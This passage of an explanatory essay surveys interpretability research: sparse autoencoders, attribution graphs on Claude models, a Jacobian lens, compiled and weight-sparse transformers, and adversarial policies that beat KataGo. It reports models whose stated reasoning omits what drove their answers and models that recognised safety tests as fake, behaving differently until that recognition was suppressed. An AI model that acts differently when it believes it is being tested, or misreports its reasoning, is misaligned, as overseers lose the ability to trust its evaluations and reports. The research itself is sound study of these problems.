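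Two early results from Anthropic made the method popular. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) split 512 neurons in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 units, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) applied autoencoders with up to 34 million units to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers forced it far above its normal range, the model generated text saying it was the bridge. This showed that the unit affected the output in the way its label suggested. But the autoencoders' copies of the activations captured roughly 65 per cent or more of the variation, so they may have missed a good deal of what the model was doing.

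### Are the units really the model's own?

The loss measures how accurate and sparse the copy is, but not whether its units are the ones the model uses. In 2025, several groups tested how much this matters.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 units each and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, about 30 per cent of the units appeared in both runs. This would be surprising if the units were the model's natural building blocks.

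A possible reply is that the runs divide up the same information differently. Ameisen and colleagues found something like this when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No single unit was active on all twelve, and units became more specific as the researchers trained larger dictionaries. A general unit can also miss cases that more specific units take over, such as a unit for American cities that isn't active for New York or Los Angeles. The researchers deal with this by grouping related units by hand. That seems reasonable for explaining one answer, but it makes the units in the explanation partly the researchers' choice.

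Thomas Heap and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The automatically written labels for the autoencoders' units often scored about as well as those for trained models. Even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, so a unit may respond reliably to a word although the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing results with random networks and checking whether the units represent anything more abstract than particular words, but they don't conclude that the method is useless. Interventions like the one with the Golden Gate Bridge also help, because they test whether a unit affects what the model writes, which a label score doesn't measure.

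The most damaging result for practical purposes came from Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, even on kinds of requests missing from its training data. Probes that used only a small number of autoencoder units did noticeably worse on those unfamiliar requests, and the team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This result favors the linear probe when people already know what they want to detect. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding something unexpected, because a probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for.

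### A substitute model and a graph for one prompt

An autoencoder shows which units are active but not how one affects another. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a related network called a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts the outputs of a model's neuron layers from their inputs, so it can replace them, whereas an autoencoder only reproduces the activations it is given. Each transcoder unit reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that neuron layer and all later ones. As with an autoencoder, the loss balances accuracy against activity, but the penalty on a unit levels off as the unit becomes more active.

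Replacing the neurons with these units gives a substitute model. The researchers built one for a small 18-layer model and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. These are the figures for the largest versions:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 10 million | 30 million |
| Units active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Error in reproducing the neuron layers | 11.5% | 21.7% |

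When the 18-layer substitute ran by itself, its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original model's on half the test prompts. The researchers left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so the substitute might match it more often on ordinary text.

To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the substitute in two ways. They copy the attention weights from the original model's run, and at each point they add a term, called an error node, equal to whatever the substitute got wrong there. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

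With attention fixed, one unit's direct effect on another is its activation times a weight. For example, a unit with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a later unit adds 2 to that unit's total. If other units add 1.5 and −0.5, and an error node adds 1, the total is 4, and a quarter of it is unexplained. An attribution graph shows all these contributions as arrows, from the words of the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less influential parts. For one prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced the researchers' measure of completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

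*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for capitals to produce "Austin". Units for Dallas also contributed to "Austin" more directly, so the model seems to have used both reasoning and a shortcut.

The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas units made Haiku name other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas units and activated California units found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

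These tests are less strict than they may look. The researchers usually change whole groups of units, often by more than the units would change naturally, and choose the layers where the effect is largest. Their method also holds some activations fixed during the intervention, so part of the agreement with the graph is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the graph's estimate of how much one unit influences another and the effect of removing the first unit. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but became much worse over many layers.

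### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They chose the published examples from these successes.

Some of the failures have clear causes. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because a unit was active on the correct option. The graph didn't show how the model identified that option, because this depended on attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malicious software in which the spelling and capitals were scrambled. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

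The graphs also show only active units by default, so if the model gives an answer because a unit was switched off, the graph leaves out that important unit. A record of Deep Blue's search, by comparison, could include every branch that it cut off and the score that justified the cut. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps. Anthropic has released software for drawing them on models with public weights, so other researchers can look for further failures.

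### 36 + 59

Addition makes the labels easier to check. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each unit's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which describes the unit completely for this task. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph contained these two paths, along with another of intermediate precision:

| | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Input units | Near 36, near 60 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
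| Lookup unit | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | 6 plus 9 in the last place |
| Result | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The rough estimate and the exact last digit can together give the exact sum, though neither is enough alone. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit. For example, if the size path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

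The lookup step is necessary because a single unit cannot detect a sum directly. For example, a unit that detects pairs of numbers adding up to 5 should switch on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The unit's total is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the unit is on for both correct pairs, it must also be on for at least one of the wrong ones. A single layer without a ReLU cannot compute XOR for the same reason. A unit that switches on for only one pair of digits avoids the problem, and later units can combine the pairs that give the same result.

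Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the units for a number ending in 6, the size path hardly changed but the last digit did, and Haiku confidently answered 98. When they suppressed the units for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. The graph predicted which part of the answer would change, but not the new digit. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98, since 9 + 9 = 18, but not the 1 in 91, since 6 + 6 = 12.

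The lookup unit for 6 and 9 was also active in other kinds of text, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this unit with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. This is good evidence for the label, because it was based on simple sums but could be used to predict correctly how an intervention would affect a citation.

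Even so, the researchers had mislabelled such units when they looked only at passages of text. They thought a unit for 6 plus 9 was for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed. They could correct this by checking every possible sum, but a unit for refusals, for example, can't be checked this way because there is no complete list of harmful requests.

There may also be more than one good description of how language models add. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that the models arrange numbers in ways that fit the Clock procedure from modular addition, with separate calculations for remainders such as modulo 2, 5 and 10. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own size and digit units as broadly consistent with this, but some important units, such as those for numbers beginning with 9, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

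### Explanations that don't report the calculation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the graph for its answer in this conversation contained the same input, lookup and sum units as before. The graph is incomplete, so Haiku may also have done some carrying, but its reply omitted a method that the interventions had shown to be important.

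The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums were right, by whatever method worked. The model learned to explain addition from training text that describes how people add. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the method. Every step of Haiku's explanation is readable and correct, but checking those steps doesn't show how Haiku computed the sum. Deep Blue's logs were different because the program printed numbers from the search that was choosing its move.

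Reasoning that a model writes *before* its answer could be more informative, because the model reads its own text as it continues. If it writes down a carried 1, it can use that 1 in the next step. But the written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

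### Reading words that the model hasn't written

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic described a different way to find unwritten steps. They looked for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

The Jacobian lens is a new method for reading a language model's activations, named after the mathematical term for the kind of table it uses. For each layer, researchers worked out how a small change in each activation would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a table J. To read an activation list h, they multiply it by J and pass the result to the model's normal last step, which scores every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens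 that Sandmann and colleagues used on Leela is similar, but doesn't correct for what the skipped layers usually do.

In one test, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. They also took effect at an earlier layer than swaps of the answers themselves, which makes it less likely that the direction for "ant" simply contained the answer 6.

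The lens can also show the steps of a longer calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 represented 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers. In another test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although nothing in the written text revealed that the model was doing arithmetic.

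Only about 25 of the lens's directions are noticeably active at any one time, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. The researchers compare them to a workspace that many parts of the model can use, but much of what the model does seems to bypass it. In one test, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked about a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

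The same is true of counting characters, which Gurnee had studied earlier in work on line breaks. When Sonnet 4.5 was just continuing fixed-width text, no counts appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model can use a count without representing it in the form it uses to report it. Something similar may explain why Haiku could not describe how it had added 36 and 59, although nobody tested this.

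A model can use written reasoning in place of some of the workspace. The researchers suppressed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. This made the model much worse at questions that needed an unwritten intermediate step, but hardly affected tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. On school mathematics problems, the suppression did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This suggests that the written steps were part of the calculation, unlike the carried 1 in Haiku's explanation.

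The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some readings from later layers. They also can't predict which tasks will use the workspace. Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open model, but the main results so far come from Anthropic's study of its own models.

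### What an incomplete map is good for

Transluce's experiment with 9.9 and 9.11 has the same strengths and weaknesses as these maps. Its labels were good enough to correct Llama's mistake, but Yudkowsky points out in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that knowing something related to the meaning of millions of activations is different from knowing everything a single one means. He compares the achievement to climbing one more foot of a thousand-foot mountain. He also doubts that interpretability can catch up at its current pace, because each generation of models is much more complex than the last.

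He seems right about the difference. Ameisen and colleagues say that their labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a unit is active. Nobody can work out the effects of changing the "Texas" units as exactly as an engineer could work out the effects of changing an entry in Deep Blue's rook table.

An incomplete label can still be useful, however. Lindsey and colleagues used their labels to study why Haiku sometimes invents facts. They found "can't answer" units that are active by default when someone asks a question, and units for familiar names and known answers that suppress them. Haiku answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan played because the question activates the suppressing units, but it declines when asked about the made-up name Michael Batkin, which doesn't activate them. When the researchers activated the "known answer" units during the Batkin question, Haiku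 named a sport more or less at random.

This also helped explain a mistake Haiku made without any intervention, when it credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper he didn't write. The units for known names and answers were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, even though Haiku couldn't answer correctly. When the researchers suppressed these units strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. The explanation is partial. For instance, activating the units for unknown names didn't make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than normal activity.

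The Jacobian lens may be useful for checking safety tests. In some tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Suppressing those words sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the test had missed. An evaluator can learn from this that a good result may be misleading, even without a full account of the network. The absence of such words is much weaker evidence that the result can be trusted. The researchers warn that training might make a harmful behaviour so automatic that it no longer passes through the workspace, as with the line breaks.

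## Compiled and sparse transformers: is the matrix form to blame?

Language models differ from Deep Blue in at least three ways that might make them harder to read. They consist of large tables of real numbers, those numbers come from training rather than from people's choices, and the models have to predict almost any text, which may take an enormous amount of detail. Researchers can partly separate the effects of form, training and task by changing one and keeping the other two fixed.

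### A transformer that someone wrote

If the matrix form were to blame, a transformer would be hard to read even if people had determined all its weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that makes such transformers. A person writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do, and the compiler works out weights that run the program, without any training.

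One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x's:

1. Mark each x with 1 and every other letter with 0.
2. At each place in the text, select that letter and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected letters.

Step 1 becomes a layer of ReLU neurons, and steps 2 and 3 become an attention layer. The compiled model has 14 activations at each place in the text. Twelve describe the input, such as which letter it is and where it stands. The other two hold the results. For the text "xacx", they end up as:

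| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this letter an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of x's so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The attention layer gives each selected letter a score of 100 and every other letter a score of 0. Each extra point multiplies a letter's share of the attention by about 2.7, so the selected letters split almost all of it equally. The weighted average is therefore the fraction.

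If an engineer changes the mark on the "a" from 0 to 1 before the attention layer runs, the fractions must be 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. The model meets Yudkowsky and Soares's standard about as fully as Deep Blue's rook table did, even though it is made of the same kinds of tables as a language model. The matrix form alone therefore doesn't make a network unreadable.

Its numbers can still be easy to misread. Another program sorts a list by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller. In the list 30, 10, 20, the count for 30 is 2, so 30 goes last. Attention can only average, so the model makes 30 attend equally to 10, 20 and a marker at the start of the list, and records the marker's share of the attention, which is 1/3. The next layer computes 1 ÷ (1/3) − 1 = 2. Few people would guess from the activation alone that 1/3 means two numbers are smaller.

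### What happened when training compressed it

Compiled models are wasteful because every variable has its own place in the list of activations, even when it isn't in use. Lindner and colleagues shortened the list by training a single table that compresses the activations into fewer numbers whenever a layer writes them and expands them whenever a layer reads them. They kept all the other weights fixed and trained the table to keep the model's output correct and each layer's results close to the original ones.

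The letter-counting model worked essentially as well with six numbers as with 14. In a version with eight numbers, the marks and the fractions mostly kept their own directions. The model dropped the activations for a, b and c, which it doesn't need, and stored the letters' positions in overlapping directions. This is superposition, as in the toy networks, but in a model that carries out a multi-step procedure.

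The sorting model changed more. After compression it was almost always right, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. A similarity of 1 would mean they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the model stores a number's place in the sorted list. The original has a separate activation for each possible place, so it stores the last of three places as (0, 0, 1). The compressed model seems to use one activation whose size gives the place.

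The matrix form and the task stayed the same here. Training changed only one table, under pressure to preserve the original computation, but it still made one of the compiler's labels wrong. This is decent evidence that training makes networks harder to read, though on a tiny scale. The researchers could also recognise the new encoding fairly easily because they knew which program the model had started from.

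### Testing methods on a known answer

A compiled model, like the microprocessor, lets researchers check their methods against a known answer. Arthur Conmy and colleagues used Tracr to check a method for finding circuits automatically. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) addresses the problem of recovering a program from the compiled weights.

Lindner and colleagues regard such tests as a minimum requirement. A method that can't find the letter counter is seriously doubtful, but one that finds it may succeed only because each variable in the model lies along its own axis. Rotating or compressing the activations would make the test harder. The compiler also can't express some things. For example, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, while a RASP program gives one definite output.

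Compiling a model also requires already knowing a procedure for the task. Nobody can write a program that continues any text as well as a language model does, and Lindner and colleagues don't expect anyone ever to compile a model that can. Tracr therefore provides little evidence about whether large models are unreadable because of their task.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, kept the matrices and the training but forced most of the weights to be zero. They trained transformers to predict Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually tightened the limit, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They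 also limited the number of nonzero activations, generally to about one in four.

A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places, so the researchers expected each task to involve fewer parts. To test this, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model made it much worse at the task.

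The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to opening quotation marks, both single and double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark the model predicts.

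### Predicting mistakes from a bracket counter

Another circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It is almost the same as the letter counter from Tracr, except that training found it:

1. An activation marks each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages these marks over the text so far.
3. A second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If it is, the model predicts two closing brackets.

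An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (an invented figure). A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so after ten tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both. After 40 tokens the average is 0.05, so we would expect the model to close only one by mistake. If a comment before a simple list contains an unmatched opening bracket, we would expect the model to close two brackets when it should close one, because two opening brackets in ten tokens again give 0.2.

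Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then found them in the model. The mistake with long lists appeared in the full model as well as in the isolated circuit, and dense models of similar ability made it too. Predicting unseen errors from a mechanism is a better result than most in this field.

But it doesn't amount to understanding every number. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six main channels of the bracket counter have 283 connections. Only some nodes mean the same thing throughout the training text. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand partly because the circuits looked simple, and they spent about a day on each.

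### Are the small circuits what the model uses?

Freezing the rest of the model at its average may make a circuit look more self-contained than it is. Suppose a circuit computes A + B, and B varies in the full model, but the test holds it at its average. The circuit may then do the task with A alone, although the full model relies on both. Gao and colleagues checked that removing their circuits harms performance, which reduces this worry, but they acknowledge that the circuits fail a stricter test, in which researchers replace supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts and swap activations that supposedly mean the same thing.

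Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments in 2026 and confirmed the main results. But his report, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the whole model computes. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models at several levels of sparsity, partly to measure how much sparsity affects researchers' conclusions about circuits.

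Other follow-up work does not choose a task in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, find where in a text the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then restore the weight only where the rule applies.

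For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies brings the increase down to 0.002, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the effect. A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies undoes at least 75 per cent of the increase, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25 per cent. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

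| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The two story models are the most useful comparison because they have the same design and training text. Sparsity seems to make individual weights several times more likely to have a short description, but about nine in ten still lack one. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, whereas an engineer who looked up an entry in Deep Blue's rook table knew both when it mattered and what it did.

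### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so scattered zeros save little computation. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, which rules out training the most capable systems this way.

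In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

They also tried using a sparse model to study a dense one, training the sparse model together with small translators between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's activation for "double quotation mark" to resemble the one for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. This method might eventually make it possible to explain small parts of a large model without replacing it, but two examples are weak evidence.

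### Rewriting a network as rules

People who dislike matrices often imagine if-then rules as the readable alternative. But a ReLU network already is a set of such rules, because each neuron either passes its total on or outputs zero. The counting network for XOR, written with s for x₁ + x₂, is equivalent to:

- If s is 0 or less, the output is 0.
- If s is between 0 and 1, the output is s.
- If s is more than 1, the output is 2 − s.

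*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (a network without attention or loops) can be rewritten as a decision tree that gives exactly the same output for every input. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) show how to build such trees from networks that choose actions.

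The trouble is the number of branches. Each neuron can be on or off, so M neurons allow up to 2ᴹ combinations, each of which may need its own rule. Some combinations may never occur. The counting network has two neurons but only three rules, because its second neuron can't be on while the first is off. But Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that for a related kind of network, M neurons are enough to represent a tree with all 2ᴹ endpoints. That is about 4.3 billion endpoints for 32 neurons, and it would be a 155-digit number for the 512 neurons in the modular addition network.

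The individual rules may not be readable either. A branch in such a tree may test whether a weighted sum of thousands of inputs is above zero, which is no clearer than the neuron it came from. Rewriting matrices as rules can therefore leave the network just as hard to interpret, or make it harder because the description is no longer compact.

### How hard is it to answer a question about a model?

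A different way to compare forms is to ask how long a computer needs to answer questions about them. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three kinds of model whose inputs are bits and whose output is 0 or 1. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total reaches a threshold. A decision diagram asks about one bit at a time, and never about the same bit twice on one path. Decision trees of this kind are a special case. The networks have layers of ReLU neurons. These are two of the results:

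| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k bits of this input change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| If some bits are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give an output of 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A method runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. #P-complete problems are the hardest in a corresponding family of counting problems, and researchers generally consider them harder than NP-complete problems.

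The question about changing bits is easy for a linear model because the largest weights matter most. Suppose the output is 1 when 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ − 4 is at least 0, and the input is (1,1,1), which gives 6. Turning off the first bit lowers this to 1, and turning off the second as well lowers it to −2, so at least two bits must change to change the output. In a network, a bit may push the output up or down depending on other bits, so no such ranking works in general.

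These results support the common view that networks are harder to explain, but they don't show that a particular trained network is. They concern the worst case, and training may produce networks that are much easier to explain, or that are hard for other reasons. Running time is also measured relative to the size of the model, so a question that takes polynomial time to answer on a decision tree is still impractical if the tree was converted from a small network and has 4.3 billion endpoints.

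The ranking also depends on the question. Linear models fall into the same complexity class as networks for exact counting, although the count is easy to approximate for linear models and probably not for networks. Finding the fewest input bits that guarantee the current output is easier for linear models than for decision trees. Barceló and colleagues say that their measure isn't a definition of human understanding. It also covers only questions about single inputs, so it doesn't address what an activation means.

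### Was a readable alternative possible?

Yudkowsky and others have complained that AI developers build "giant inscrutable matrices" and suggested that the field should have looked for something easier to understand. The usual reply is that the matrix form is not to blame, because any program that predicted human writing equally well would need to capture roughly as much about the world and would be about as hard to read. Defenders of this view add that matrices are at least easier to study than a brain, the other known example of a very capable system.

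Tracr and the decision trees support the part of this reply about form. The claim about equal ability is harder to assess, because nobody has built the alternative. It also confuses the amount of detail with how the detail is organised. A hand-written program with a billion lines would be too long for anyone to read, but if it stored the capital of Texas in one labelled place, an engineer could change that entry and know which answers would change. Superposition makes such an edit difficult, and the task may not require superposition. The sparse models support this possibility, since they learned to predict Python about as well as certain dense models and did simple tasks with much smaller circuits.

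Chess is the best case for Yudkowsky's side, because Stockfish was far stronger than any human player even when its evaluation was hand-written. So a task that people find extremely hard can have a readable solution. But the hand-written evaluation wasn't as good as the network that replaced it. Chess also has fixed rules, and a program's search can correct a crude evaluation. Hand-written systems for understanding ordinary language never came close to what trained networks can do.

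It is therefore still unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the task. Gao and colleagues propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which would be a much better test than closing brackets. If circuits for harder tasks stayed small enough to follow, the task would seem to contribute less to the difficulty. The researchers admit that capable models may instead do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

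## Go programs: strength known in aggregate, failures not foreseen

People who can't read a program's steps can still know a good deal about its results. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. To guess either player's next move, he would pick the best one he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief only helps him predict how the game ends. The final position will probably be one of the many in which Kasparov has won.

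He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows where his friend wants to go and trusts him to get there.

A commenter named Richard replied that this isn't strange. If someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, we can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather. But we also know how a thermostat works, whereas our prediction that Kasparov will win rests only on his record of beating other players.

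### What a rating predicts

Elo ratings turn such a record into numbers. If a player is rated d points below an opponent, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

For a gap of 200 points, this gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.24 and the stronger player 0.76. Only the difference between the ratings matters. According to *Skill and Prediction and Cheating at Chess*, the absolute numbers have no meaning on their own.

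Tang and colleagues give a rating of 2747 for the first version of Stockfish and 3692 for version 18, a gap of 945 points. The older program should therefore score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^2.3625) = 1 ÷ 231.4 = 0.0043

per game, or about 0.4 points in 100 games. That could mean one draw in every 116 games and no wins at all. Nobody needs to understand either program's evaluation to make this prediction. It does assume that the two ratings are on the same scale, and Tang and colleagues take them from different sources.

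The formula also assumes that one number can describe a player's strength against everyone. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each scores 50 per cent overall, so they all get the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts an even match for every pair.

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, has ratings based on about two million games. The project uses a variety of networks in these games to avoid inflated ratings, but it warns on its website that the ratings may still be slightly inflated because all of the networks are KataGo networks.

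### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. A group with two separate empty points inside it, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

Like Leela, KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero. Its developers measure the size of its tree search in visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it:

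1. The adversary began with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves.
2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights.
3. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones when it was winning often enough. Later, the researchers also gave KataGo more search.

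The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while the adversary still had a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, territory containing those stones didn't count. The adversary then passed too and won. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

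They repeated the training against the patched version, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. These results are for KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
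| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, while the adversary used only 600 visits. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

From the games in the second row alone, the Elo formula would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. But human amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. No set of ratings can fit all three results without placing amateurs above professionals.

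People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other strong programs. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, one participant mentions a report of success from a player ranked 5 kyu, an ordinary club level.

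### Why KataGo misjudges a ring

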